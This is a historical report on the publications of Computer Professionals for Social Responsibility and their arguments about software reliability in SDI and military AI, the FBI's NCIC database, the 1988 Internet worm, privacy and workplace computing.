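# The newsletter and publications of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

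## What did CPSR publish, and when?

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was an American organisation of computer scientists and engineers, active from 1981 to 2013. It began by opposing the use of computers and artificial intelligence in nuclear weapons, and later took up privacy, policing, working conditions and public access to computer networks. Its main publication was *The CPSR Newsletter*, a national printed quarterly that started in 1983. CPSR also published longer numbered studies called working papers, and from about 2000 it added themed issues, a journal and electronic bulletins.

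### The organisation behind the titles

CPSR started as a mailing list about nuclear war. Researchers from the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a corporate laboratory in California, and nearby Stanford University formed it in October 1981 on PARC's own computer message system, according to Stanford Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025). One of them, Severo Ornstein, had begun his career on SAGE, a computerised American air defence system. The fullest history of what followed is Finn and DuPont's *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020), which draws on CPSR's archived papers and oral histories with seven of its leading figures. According to Finn and DuPont, the group was soon meeting in person, chose its name in the summer of 1982, and in early 1983 registered as a non-profit organisation and opened an office in Palo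 Alto. Writers therefore date CPSR to 1981, 1982 or 1983, usually depending on which event they mean.

Two military programmes date from 1983, the same year as the registration. In March, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), a plan for automatic defences against Soviet missiles. DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched Strategic Computing, a programme to build artificial intelligence for military use. Its three initial applications were a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system for managing a naval battle group. The two programmes became CPSR's best-known early targets, so much so that the Public Sphere Project's notice of its closure, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, mistakenly says that CPSR started in 1981 to question Strategic Computing, which began two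 years later.

CPSR modeled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, an association of doctors who had campaigned against nuclear war since the 1960s. It copied the doctors' idea of speaking as experts and their division into chapters, which were local groups free to choose their own projects. In the early years, the original chapter in Palo Alto set the national agenda. There were twenty-one chapters by the end of the decade.

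The non-profit registration greatly affected what CPSR published. Finn and DuPont describe guidelines, issued at the time, that required CPSR's primary work to be educational and barred it from introducing or lobbying for specific legislation, so writing and public speaking made up most of what a member could do in CPSR's name. Some years later, a Washington office did lobby.

### The Newsletter

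The first issue of the Newsletter was dated Summer 1983. CPSR dated issues by season and began a new volume each calendar year, so volume 1 is 1983 and volume 8 is 1990. Within a volume, Winter was normally number 1 and Fall number 4. The schedule sometimes slipped. Winter and Spring 1991 came out as one double issue, and the Winter 1994 double issue was both the last of volume 11 and the first of volume 12.

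Anyone looking for a particular issue needs this rule because published citations are sometimes wrong. Finn and DuPont date one reader's letter to Summer 1983 but number it volume 1, number 2. Summer 1983 was the first issue and Winter 1984 began volume 2, so the letter most likely appeared in Fall 1983. They also place a Spring 1994 president's column in volume 21, which looks like 12 with its digits reversed. They date an item from volume 9, number 3 to Summer 1990, but elsewhere date that issue to Summer 1991.

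Two pieces from the first issue give a fair idea of its character. "Lessons Learned", on pages 3 and 4, describes the experience of the Palo Alto chapter and was written by its co-directors, Lucy Suchman and John Larson. They explained that local meetings were a place to learn the history and politics of the arms race and to discuss "the underlying morality of technologies designed for global warfare". In public, members were to keep to the part that computers played in nuclear weapon systems and strategy. Also on page 4, Laura Gould reported that the National Computer Conference, one of the profession's major gatherings, had refused CPSR a booth. (The press picked up the story: Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* (2019) lists a folder headed "NCC turns away 'political' group".) In the letter of uncertain date, Peter Hubbard of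 the San Jose chapter saw a drift away from "the nuclear issue" and asked the editors to define what CPSR was for. Members were already using the Newsletter to argue about the organisation's purpose less than a year after it was registered.

The quarterly Newsletter soon began to open regularly with a lead essay or report. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote the front-page piece in Winter 1984, on DARPA's Strategic Computing proposal, and again in the spring, with three pages on military funding. The Fall 1985 issue opened with Jon Jacky's report of a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on whether SDI's computing could work. Jacky has since put the report online with other pieces from the period. He notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* (2023) that the national press covered the same debate, and that the Newsletter version includes more of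 what the speakers said and how the audience reacted.

The lead article was usually followed by shorter articles, letters, reviews, chapter reports and notes from the board. The page numbers in Finn and DuPont's reference list show fairly clearly that argument went at the front and the organisation's own business at the back. "From the Secretary's Desk" is on page 23 of the Fall 1989 issue, "Notes from the CPSR Board" on page 23 in Fall 1991, and "Chapter Updates" on page 25 in Winter 1995.

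The same references also give a minimum length for each issue. Jacky's 1985 report ran from page 1 to page 11, and the Fall 1990 issue had at least 31 pages. Much of the Fall 1990 issue's contents can be pieced together. Pages 1 to 15 held "Crime and Puzzlement", an essay by John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead. Barlow had just helped to found the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that gave CPSR money, and pages 16 to 18 introduced the new group. Page 19 announced a policy meeting that CPSR and the EFF were to hold together. The report of CPSR's annual meeting came on page 26, and page 31 had short items on a marketing database and a foundation grant. Finn and DuPont write that EFF documents filled the rest of the issue after Barlow's essay, but their own page references show that this is slightly overstated. Still, well over half the pages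 they cite belonged to the EFF or its founders.

In the mid-1980s, Ornstein and Gary Chapman largely decided what went into the Newsletter. Chapman, a former army medic, became CPSR's first executive director in 1985. (The Public Sphere Project says he held the post until 1992; Finn and DuPont say he held it for six years.) The only good evidence of how they chose material is an email Chapman wrote in December 1987, which Finn and DuPont found in Winograd's papers. According to it, they wanted more variety and were receiving strong submissions on civil liberties, so they printed them. Chapman recalled that civil liberties campaigners began to treat CPSR as an ally only afterwards. If he remembered correctly, this editorial decision came before the change in CPSR's programme and helped to bring it about. The Winter 1986 issue made the change official by announcing that privacy, civil liberties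 and computer security would join the military topics.

By the 1990s CPSR's publishing had become more formal. Stanford Libraries hold a style guide for the Newsletter, a file on permissions and reprints, and the papers of the board's publications committee.

The readers were mainly CPSR members. Finn and DuPont give no print run, but dues-paying membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89, so a circulation in the low thousands seems a reasonable guess for those years. Stanford has a mailing list from Fall 1984 that could establish the circulation in the early period.

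### The working papers

CPSR issued working papers separately from the Newsletter. Each was a longer study of one subject and had its own number, which began with letters marking the subject. In WS-100-5 (1988), on weapons, a CPSR study group appraised the National Test Bed, a part of SDI. In CL-100-2 (1988), on civil liberties, Mary Karen Dahl examined the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the FBI's national database of criminal records. The final digit appears to be a running count within each subject. Stanford Libraries also list ten folders labeled "Working paper #1" to "#10", so CPSR may at some point have used a single sequence for all subjects. A paper cited by a bare number therefore might not match one with a letter code.

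The Newsletter followed a seasonal schedule and had to leave room for chapter news. A working paper could appear whenever it was finished, at whatever length the subject needed. CPSR could also give one to a journalist or a congressional committee as a self-contained document. Jacky's writing from these years suggests the difference in length, although the longer piece was a book chapter rather than a working paper. Jacky's Newsletter report of the MIT debate took up parts of three pages, while the study of Strategic Computing took 38 pages, plus notes, in *Computers in Battle* (1987), a collection that Chapman edited with David Bellin for a commercial publisher.

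The two forms supported each other. A few months after Dahl's study, the Spring 1989 Newsletter opened with seven pages on CPSR's findings about the NCIC, followed by an account of testimony to a House subcommittee. The Newsletter also told readers that CPSR sold a set of short papers on why SDI's software would fail. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985, wrote these at the University of Victoria in Canada, so they were not CPSR working papers, but members would have come across them in much the same way.

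By the mid-1990s, CPSR's reports and its newsletter overlapped even more. "Serving the Community", CPSR's proposals for the Clinton administration's national data network, was both a policy report that CPSR delivered to the White House and the opening article of the Winter 1994 Newsletter.

### The later titles

Stanford Libraries hold folders of the Newsletter from volume 1 through volume 16, which takes the run to 1998. The Newsletter continued for some years after that. Around 2001, CPSR was producing issues that each covered a single subject. Some earlier issues had also had a main subject, including one in 1986 that featured civil liberties and one in 1990 that was mostly about Barlow and the EFF.

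*The CPSR Journal* came after the themed issues and appears to have replaced the Newsletter as the place for longer articles. The date of the change is hard to determine. A library catalogue entry dates the last Newsletter to 2002, but the entry has problems, discussed below.

*PING!* was a bulletin for members. CPSR listed issues of it from 2000 to 2002, and Stanford Libraries have two volumes. It overlapped with the themed issues, so it cannot have simply replaced the Newsletter. The old quarterly had always carried both essays and news of the organisation. Probably the news moved to *PING!* and the essays moved to the themed issues and then the *Journal*.

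The *Compiler*, a monthly email from CPSR, then took over the members' news. CPSR's web pages give different starting years for it, 2002 on one and 2003 on another. It may have overlapped with *PING!* for some months if it began in 2002, but a 2003 start would put it after the last listed issue of *PING!*.

Stanford Libraries also list a folder for *CPSR Forum*, volume 1, number 1, with no date. It may have been a trial that ended after one issue.

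CPSR dissolved in May 2013.

### Chapter and working-group publications

All the titles so far were national, but chapters also published their own newsletters, which are easy to confuse with the quarterly because their names often included "CPSR" and "newsletter". Stanford Libraries hold newsletters from the chapter in Madison, Wisconsin, and one from Seattle dated May 1990. Working groups, which brought members together by subject rather than by city, also produced material, such as a June 1988 draft bibliography on computers in the workplace. A chapter newsletter is good evidence of what members in one city were doing, but chapters chose their work so freely that it is weak evidence of what CPSR as a whole thought.

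San José State University's catalogue of early electronic journals seems to combine the Portland chapter's newsletter with CPSR's national one. The entry is titled *CPSR /PDX Newsletter* (PDX is the code for Portland's airport) and gives a first issue on 22 October 1988 and a last issue in 2002. But the address is 459 Hamilton, Palo Alto, where CPSR had its national office, and the web links lead to the index of the national Newsletter. The 1988 date is presumably Portland's, because the national Newsletter was already in its sixth volume by then. The 2002 date more likely belongs to the national Newsletter, though the entry alone isn't enough to confirm this. The entry also lists an email list and a download from the online service America Online, which could belong to either newsletter.

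## What did the Newsletter argue about computers in weapons?

CPSR's writers on weapons repeatedly argued that a computer is reliable only in situations its designers foresaw, and that a nuclear war would be full of situations nobody had foreseen. They used this argument first against Strategic Computing and then against SDI.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983, set out a programme costing about $600 million over its first five years. It included a self-driving vehicle that would interpret its surroundings and plan its own route, a pilots' assistant for aircrew who received more information than they could handle, and a naval system that would forecast events, propose courses of action and explain its reasoning. DARPA also looked ahead to "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out attacks.

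DARPA began its case for artificial intelligence by arguing that its existing computers could not adapt to surprises. Its example was a radar meant to track every aircraft in range. The other side in a recent conflict, which owned the same radar, sent aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar hovered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Engineers took several days to recreate the situation at home, write a fix and fly the new software to the radar sites. DARPA wanted machines that could cope with such tricks on their own, and it put much of its hope in "expert systems", programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

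Finn and DuPont are the main guide to Terry Winograd's two Newsletter articles of 1984, on the plan and on military funding, though they take only a little from them. They cite both articles for the difficult questions that AI weapons raised for members with anti-war roots. They also cite the article on military funding, along with an interview, for the point that people knew Xerox PARC as a place to do computing research without pressure to apply for DARPA money. That mattered because military funding dominated American computer science at the time, so anyone who refused it on principle gave up a large share of the money available.

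Three of CPSR's leaders made the fuller argument in 1984 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear and other dangers. Severo Ornstein, Lucy Suchman and Brian Cantwell Smith, the organisation's first president, wrote that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They therefore opposed using such systems for "decision-making in situations of potentially devastating consequence".

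The three also published an assessment of the plan in a leading professional journal in February 1985, and the magazine *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted it a few months later. The assessment applies the limit to any system, "however complex, and whether or not it incorporates AI". DARPA saw the radar's failure as a reason to build more adaptable programs, but in CPSR's view such programs handle more situations and still have limits, which their designers may not know. A more adaptable radar might have handled four aircraft splitting up, but an opponent who owned the same radar could have looked for another situation it couldn't handle.

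CPSR did not reject all military computing, but its conclusion did rule out DARPA's most extreme example, defence against nuclear missiles. DARPA expected that such a defence would have to react so fast that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". It also expected the factors behind each decision to be very complex and unpredictable. DARPA saw this as a reason to develop better machines, but CPSR saw it as a reason not to hand the decision over to them.

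Ornstein, Smith and Suchman also objected that DARPA meant to tie the research it funded closely to military needs, when researchers might otherwise have chosen their own direction. DARPA said openly that it chose its applications partly for the "pull" they would exert on the underlying technology. In Finn and DuPont's more cynical account, DARPA's managers included the military applications to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress. If that is right, the managers may have cared more about basic research than CPSR feared, though researchers would still have had to show military results.

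Mark Stefik, another PARC computer scientist, defended the programme in *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985). He pointed out that computer science had historically received only about a tenth of DARPA's budget, and that most of the budget had gone to ordnance and aerospace. According to Finn and DuPont, supporters like Stefik saw a chance to change computer science research for generations. CPSR worried because it expected a change on the same scale. Jon Jacky, who was harsher about the programme's defenders, describes his 1987 chapter on Strategic Computing as covering a "formerly benevolent sponsor" that had become "militant and politicized", and the "evasions" of its apologists among computer scientists. His account of the defenders therefore needs checking against what people like Stefik wrote.

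### The case against SDI's software

SDI brought the reliability argument to a much larger audience. In June 1985 *The Atlantic* published an article by Jacky, which he believes was the first in a popular magazine to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. On 28 June, David Parnas resigned from the SDI panel on battle-management computing. That fall, Jacky reported for the Newsletter on an MIT debate featuring four prominent computer scientists. By December, *Scientific American* had published *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, in which Lin (1985) warned that reliable software for such a system might be impossible.

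Parnas was the most valuable of these critics to CPSR, partly because he did not share its general outlook. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) stressed that he had never objected to defence work or military funding of research. He had consulted widely for the Defense Department and spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. In his resignation letter, which Finn and DuPont quote, he called SDI's goals unattainable and was scathing about the panel. "I could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone", he wrote, and he thought some of the first speakers were delighted to have endless technical problems.

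Eight short essays accompanied the letter. Parnas began with how software differs from older kinds of engineering. In most traditional engineering, a small change in a system's input produces a small change in its output, so an engineer can calculate how the system will behave between the points tested. Software doesn't work this way, because a program can be in an enormous number of distinct states, and behaving correctly in one doesn't guarantee that it will behave correctly in the next. Computer hardware also has many states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely. Programs rarely contain such repetition.

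Programs therefore become reliable mainly when people use them, find the errors and correct them. Parnas had seen this in the armed forces, where programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and where the walls of computer trucks used in Vietnam still carried debugging notes. Better methods helped less than their inventors hoped. In 1977 the Navy had asked him to show what academic methods could do by rebuilding one of its real-time programs. The job was supposed to take two to four years but was still going on in 1985. He concluded that good methods reduce errors without eliminating them, and that they work best for people who have built similar systems, which nobody had done in the case of SDI.

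Programmers would also be unable to learn from using a missile defence. No one could test the whole system under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. That war might last about an hour, which is too short to find and fix a bug. The programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys, which the attacker could change on the day of the attack. They also could not know which of their own computers and communication links would still be working.

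Parnas thought AI would make matters worse. Builders of expert systems typically added a new rule whenever they found a case the old rules got wrong. He trusted the resulting programs even less than badly structured ordinary ones, because "One never knows when the program will fail." An expert system also needs a human expert to copy, and Parnas doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

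The Newsletter ran Parnas's "Why I Won't Work on SDI", subtitled "One View of Professional Responsibility", on its front page in Spring 1986. His refusal followed from the argument in the 1985 essays that nobody could be confident the system would work, because nobody could test it properly. Reagan had asked for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", but a government that lacks confidence in its defences cannot give up the missiles it relies on to deter an attack. SDI therefore could not achieve its stated purpose, however much money it received. Some colleagues thought the programme was worth funding for its research alone, but Parnas considered military funding of computer science inefficient and ineffective.

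This argument holds even if SDI would have worked perfectly the first time, because the government could not have known that beforehand and would still have had to keep its missiles. Critics often made the stronger claim that the software could not work at all, and Parnas came close to it when he wrote that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, and it is enough to show that SDI could not achieve Reagan's original goal.

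CPSR also presented its case to audiences with a slide and audio show called "Reliability and Risk". The 1987 training packet for its speakers described SDI as "an armed early warning system" that would respond instantly to an attack. Steve Berlin of the Boston chapter, who wrote a sample talk, also complained that the government had developed the programme without consulting its foreign policy advisers, its arms control advisers or Congress.

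### Could anyone verify the software?

The sharpest reply came from John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI research. In notes from the summer of 1985, he named Parnas and CPSR as his opponents. His central claim, in the drafts *Computing for SDI* (1985), was that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. He made the same point to three members of Congress at the suggestion of Robert Jastrow, one of SDI's main scientific defenders. He also raised it at a press conference during a major AI meeting, where it drew only one question.

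McCarthy was right that no such law exists. Critics were also arguing about a system nobody had designed yet. An official panel had estimated that it would need about 10 million instructions, but McCarthy thought any estimate was arbitrary until SDI's managers had chosen their sensors and weapons. This does little to weaken Parnas's argument, which depended on the lack of realistic tests and the enemy's freedom to surprise the designers, because both would be problems even for a much smaller program.

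McCarthy offered AT&T's telephone switching software as a counterexample. According to his July drafts, it was about as long as the proposed SDI program and worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. (His figures were loose. McCarthy's *Statement on SDI* (1985), written in August, puts it at close to 50 million lines.) The example shows that a very large program can work without a complete rehearsal, but it is less clear how far this applies to missile defence. Parnas had listed the conditions under which software could survive the failure of some of its parts: engineers know from experience what is likely to fail, failures are rare and independent of each other, the system has spare capacity, and a missed deadline does no lasting harm. A telephone network comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a missile defence meets none of them, because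 an attacker would try to make many parts fail at once.

McCarthy proposed two substitutes for a real test. One was simulation under conditions more demanding than engineers expected in the real world. SDI's managers had a similar idea and planned to simulate the system at a facility called the National Test Bed. The conclusions of CPSR's working paper on the test bed are available mainly through Finn and DuPont, who cite it as an example of CPSR's view that developing SDI would be largely guesswork because the software would be too large and complex to trust. Simulating a heavier attack than expected, with more missiles and decoys, will expose many ordinary bugs, but the basic difficulty is that programmers cannot include a tactic that has not occurred to them. DARPA's radar, for example, might well have passed a simulation with hundreds of aircraft if none had flown in a group of four and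 then split up.

His other substitute was mathematical proof, checked by computer. Parnas objected that the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and that long proofs were untrustworthy because nobody but their authors would read them. McCarthy's optimism about what proof can do for large programs has held up better than Parnas's pessimism. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, also has a machine-checked proof. The computer checks every step, so a person no longer has to read the whole proof. By 2026 AI systems could also write long formal proofs, which removes much of the labour that once limited verification to small programs.

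Parnas's other objection applies to programs of any size. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it is supposed to do, but not that the specification is right. The designers of seL4 could largely decide for themselves what their system should do, although even their proof relies on assumptions about the hardware. The specification for a missile defence has to describe warheads and decoys that the enemy designs. McCarthy saw part of this problem, and wanted programs that could adapt to uncertainty about the physical environment and the enemy's weapons. Engineers might now be able to prove that a program would handle every decoy within some defined range, but no proof can show that the attacker's decoys will fall within that range, which is a question for intelligence services.

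McCarthy's best point was that a defence need not be perfect. An attacker who expects to lose many missiles may decide not to attack, and the attacker's own devices for getting through would depend on software that is hard to debug. In his *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985), written for an online forum on computer hazards, McCarthy welcomed even partial protection. This is a serious case for building some defence, but not for the policy Reagan had announced, since a country with partial protection would keep its nuclear weapons. McCarthy also conceded Parnas's main premise. While arguing that the Soviet Union would not attack just because a defence was on the way, he wrote that even if SDI worked very well, perhaps nobody would "be able to be sure that it is that good".

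SDI was never built, so no one found out whether its software would have worked.

### Technical and moral objections

Much of this debate was about engineering, although many CPSR members had joined because they thought the arms race was wrong. Members had argued from the beginning about whether to say that military computing was wrong or only that it would not work. Suchman often led these discussions in 1982. Smith strongly favoured technical arguments, especially about the limits of computing. Others discussed that August whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends at all.

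The technical approach prevailed, at least in public. It let computer scientists make arguments that other peace campaigners could not. It was also open to people like Parnas, who did not object to weapons research in general and would hardly have joined a campaign against it.

But CPSR never gave up moral argument entirely, and could not have done. The *Bulletin* article argued that nobody should let AI systems make potentially catastrophic decisions, because they may fail in unforeseen situations. That conclusion rests on a judgement about which risks are acceptable as well as a technical claim, so someone can accept the technical claim and still reject the conclusion. McCarthy more or less did so. He agreed that the software would be very difficult, but he thought the existing "balance of terror" was bad enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had given reasons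 to distrust automated decisions, but to answer McCarthy they would also have had to compare the danger of a faulty defence with the danger of having none.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, openly objected to SDI on moral grounds. According to McCarthy, he argued that it was a technological solution to a problem that people should solve morally. McCarthy replied that moral progress was so slow that almost the only moral problems even partly solved were those that could be turned into technological ones, and gave contraception as an example. McCarthy's *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (December 1984) had sketched a rival organisation under CPSR's own name that would promote beneficial uses of computers, such as databases that could expose fake medical and legal degrees.

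The technical approach also left CPSR open to a charge of bad faith. In his August statement, McCarthy feared that colleagues had "exaggerated the relevance of their technical knowledge and experience" to help the campaign against SDI. The charge is hard to sustain against Parnas, given his record of military work. It is stronger against CPSR, whose general statement deplored the use of its members' skills to build weapons that added to "our common peril". The members plainly had political reasons to want SDI's software to be impossible, so their arguments deserve careful checking, but their main argument, about testing, holds up.

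A reliability argument also depends on people worrying about the system. Finn and DuPont judge that such arguments became much less persuasive once the Cold War ended. But in February 1991 Jeff Johnson, a member of CPSR's board, urged the organisation to revive its work on reliability and risk. He thought it wrong to assume that world events would end interest in how the military used computers in critical systems.

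## What did CPSR publish on privacy, police databases and work?

The Winter 1986 Newsletter carried several pieces on civil liberties and made the topic one of CPSR's regular subjects. Finn and DuPont quote the editors as assuring members that this concern had "always been part of CPSR's charter". In a 1987 email, Chapman instead attributed the change to a wish for variety and a supply of good submissions.

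The two accounts are compatible. CPSR's general statement of 1982 described an alliance concerned about the impact of computers on society, which is broad enough to include police records. But that doesn't explain why the editors took up the subject in 1986 rather than 1983, and their announcement shows they knew they were making a change. Chapman's account of the timing is probably more reliable, because he was describing his own decision less than two years later and had no obvious reason to make it sound more accidental than it was.

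### The FBI's database

The FBI began running the NCIC, its national crime database, in 1967. *A Preliminary Assessment of the National Crime Information Center*, by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a nationwide network through which criminal justice agencies could look up wanted people, stolen vehicles and other stolen property. By the late 1980s the database held 19.4 million records, and officials searched it about 700,000 times a day to check people ranging from traffic violators to Peace Corps applicants.

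In the mid-1980s the Justice Department was considering a plan to include in the FBI's database white-collar suspects who had not been convicted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRA and ACLU Join in Fight to Keep Some Names Out*, the National Rifle Association joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in opposing the plan, although the two groups rarely agreed. Both were used to arguing about rights, and CPSR's members could also ask how well the database worked.

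Richard Rosenberg wrote about the NCIC for CPSR in 1986, and Mary Karen Dahl's working paper followed in 1988. This report relies solely on Finn and DuPont for its account of both. They briefly summarise CPSR's case that the system threatened privacy, was too unreliable and might produce false positives, or matches to the wrong person. They do not reproduce Dahl's error figures, so readers will need her paper to see how large she thought the problem was.

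A bad record could lead to an arrest. A police department enters a warrant with a name, a date of birth and perhaps a description. An officer in another state stops a driver and types in the driver's details. If they closely match those in the warrant, it comes up, and the officer has little at the roadside to check it against. The first department may have withdrawn the warrant without deleting the entry, or the entry may describe a real crime but name the wrong person.

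The second kind of error affected Terry Dean Rogan, a Michigan man whose wallet had been stolen. A murder suspect used Rogan's identity, and police repeatedly arrested Rogan for crimes he had not committed. The record stayed wrong after each release, so the next officer to check his name got the same match. Los Angeles, which had failed to remove his name from the database, eventually paid him $55,000.

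With so many checks, even a rare error would affect a lot of people. Suppose, for illustration, that one check in ten thousand returned a warrant for the wrong person. At 700,000 checks a day, that would be 70 false matches. If one in a thousand of the people checked really was wanted, there would also be 700 correct matches, so about one match in eleven would be wrong. An officer who knew only that the computer was right 99.99% of the time would trust a match far too much.

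This was CPSR's argument about the reliability of weapons, applied to policing, but it led to a milder conclusion. Unlike a missile defence, the NCIC was in daily use, so people could find its errors and correct them. William Bayse, the FBI's assistant director for technical services, made roughly this reply. He conceded that the system was outdated and argued that a new one would help to prevent cases like Rogan's. The FBI was already spending about $1 million a year on audits and had reduced the error rate by a quarter.

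The main dispute was over the new system, called NCIC 2000. The FBI had collected requests for 240 features from the officials who used the database. One feature would have tracked people's movements, including those of people who had not been charged with a crime. It would presumably have relied on routine checks, since each check on a listed person also shows where that person is. Other proposals would have connected the NCIC to the records of agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration.

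Don Edwards, a Democratic congressman from California, wanted independent advice before the plan went ahead, so he assembled a panel that included CPSR members. CPSR also presented its findings to a House subcommittee, and the Spring 1989 Newsletter reported on the testimony.

The FBI then dropped the tracking facility but kept the database and the rest of the redesign. Finn and DuPont get this wrong in their main text, where they write that the FBI "dropped NCIC" because of CPSR's analysis. Their note has the correct version, from a 1991 email in which Eric Roberts, then CPSR's president, told members that the FBI had abandoned a proposal to monitor people's movements "even when those individuals had not been charged with a crime".

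Later records confirm the narrower version. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the planned purchase of the new system in *ADP Procurement* (1991) and found that users strongly supported it. By GAO's 1993 testimony, *National Crime Information Center*, the database had grown to more than 24 million records, and more than 19,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States and Canada could search it.

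CPSR's clearest success therefore owed less to the reliability argument than one might expect. The strongest objection to the tracking facility was about what the police should be allowed to know. Errors would have made the facility worse, but with perfect records it would still have tracked people nobody had accused of anything, and done so more effectively.

It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to CPSR. Roberts wrote that its 1988 report had received public credit for the decision, but he was writing to his own members in a bad year for the organisation. Edwards and the ACLU had also pressed the FBI, and Bayse's officials had themselves agreed to recommend a smaller redesign. The evidence that outsiders took CPSR's technical work seriously is stronger. GAO's 1993 testimony drew on only three reports for expert assessments of the NCIC: one the MITRE Corporation prepared for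 the FBI, one by SRI International, and one CPSR prepared for a House subcommittee in 1989. The CPSR report was apparently separate from Dahl's paper, and Roberts may have conflated the two.

### The Internet worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert T. Morris began copying itself across the Internet. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, explains that the worm got into computers by using a debugging command in a common mail program and by sending another program more characters than it could hold, which let the worm run its own instructions. It also spread between computers that accepted each other's users without a password, and it guessed passwords by trying users' names forwards and backwards and then a list of 432 words. Infected machines slowed down as copies of the worm piled up. University computing staff removed it from most computers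 within three days.

CPSR issued a statement that month, and its response appeared in the Winter 1989 Newsletter. Finn and DuPont say that CPSR condemned the worm, but the long excerpt in Reynolds is mostly about the network. CPSR wanted a "critical review of our dependence on complex computer networks", especially for military purposes. It expected the flaws that Morris had used to be fixed, but others to remain. Other bodies, such as the Internet Activities Board, concentrated on users' behaviour. The Board called access to the Internet a privilege and listed conduct it considered unethical. Morris later became the first person convicted of a felony under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

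CPSR also criticised efforts to keep the worm's technical details secret, arguing that publishing a flaw is an effective way to get it corrected. The clean-up gives some support to this view, since teams at Berkeley and MIT exchanged code freely as they analysed the worm, then spread the repairs by email and telephone. But Reynolds describes the loopholes as already known, so knowing about them had not been enough to get them closed. Publication helps defenders only if they act on it, and it also helps attackers until the flaws are fixed.

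In the statement, CPSR also noted that secure networks, such as those of banks and the armed forces, sharply restrict who can use them, and it asked government, industry and universities to keep developing "network technology that provides open access to many users". CPSR was therefore asking for larger and more open networks in November 1988, before the Berlin Wall fell and well before the EFF existed. Finn and DuPont place this support later, describing a CPSR that first tried to limit computing and came to promote it after the Cold War, with money from the EFF. Asking for open networks did not contradict CPSR's work on weapons, because a flaw that is tolerable in a research network may be intolerable in a system that controls missiles.

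### Commercial data and encryption

By 1990 CPSR was also worried about the personal data that companies held. It publicly criticised Lotus Marketplace, a database of businesses and households that the software company Lotus was developing with the credit bureau Equifax. Lotus cancelled the household database in January 1991 after many complaints. Mitch Kapor, who co-founded the EFF, had founded Lotus but left in 1986. Finn and DuPont mistakenly call Marketplace his product, which would have made it an awkward target for CPSR.

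That March, CPSR held the first Conference on Computers, Freedom and Privacy in Burlingame, California. Human Rights Watch grouped the concerns raised there under free speech, privacy and access to government information, and counted CPSR among the most active participants in the debate over electronic communication.

CPSR also took up encryption. In 1991 it sponsored a conference on the subject with the EFF and RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption products. A statement that year called for "privacy-enhancing technologies", partly on the ground that they would make the economy more competitive. Finn and DuPont saw this as a sign that CPSR had become more willing to accept corporate, technological solutions to social problems. The criticism is partly fair, given who paid for the conference. Still, encryption offered a protection that did not depend on the good behaviour of officials,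 though it would not have helped Rogan, whose trouble came from a record the police already held.

Some founders doubted that CPSR should be doing this work. Winograd complained in 1991 that lawyers were producing most of it and that their arguments were "legal and social ones, not technical ones". Ornstein could not see how CPSR's expertise qualified it to comment on most of the underlying problems. Their complaint doesn't fit the NCIC reports or the worm statement very well, because both needed people who understood computers. It applies better to the work on free speech and criminal investigations that CPSR took on with the EFF, where programmers had no special authority.

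### Work

CPSR's Computers in the Workplace group studied how new computer systems were changing people's jobs. According to Finn and DuPont, the group's causes were gender equality, safer working conditions, workers' privacy and less social isolation among computer professionals. The last concerned the members' own lives, which was unusual for CPSR.

Participatory design came to CPSR from Scandinavia, where it had begun in the 1970s as a radical labour practice. The idea is that the people who will use a system should help design it, particularly those whom managers and engineers don't normally consult. In UTOPIA, a well-known project of the early 1980s, researchers and Nordic print unions designed page-layout tools with newspaper typographers, using mock-ups that the typographers could try out and change.

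CPSR hosted the first participatory design conference in the United States. Participatory design suited an organisation that had spent years warning about situations designers fail to foresee, because a typist or a machine operator may know many of those situations from experience. Finn and DuPont note that it later became a standard technique in design research. Workers' influence could easily be lost in that change, since a company can ask its staff how a screen should look without giving them any say in whether the system should record how fast they type.

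The Summer 1990 Newsletter carried an article by Siegel, Smith and Wilson on toxic chemicals and SEMATECH, a consortium of semiconductor companies in Austin, Texas, that the Pentagon partly funded. This account of the article relies solely on Finn and DuPont, who also describe the background. Many of Silicon Valley's chip workers were immigrant women who handled dangerous chemicals and had little chance of promotion. Companies had defeated attempts to form unions in the 1970s and early 1980s, partly by firing the organisers, and chemicals from the industry had polluted local water supplies.

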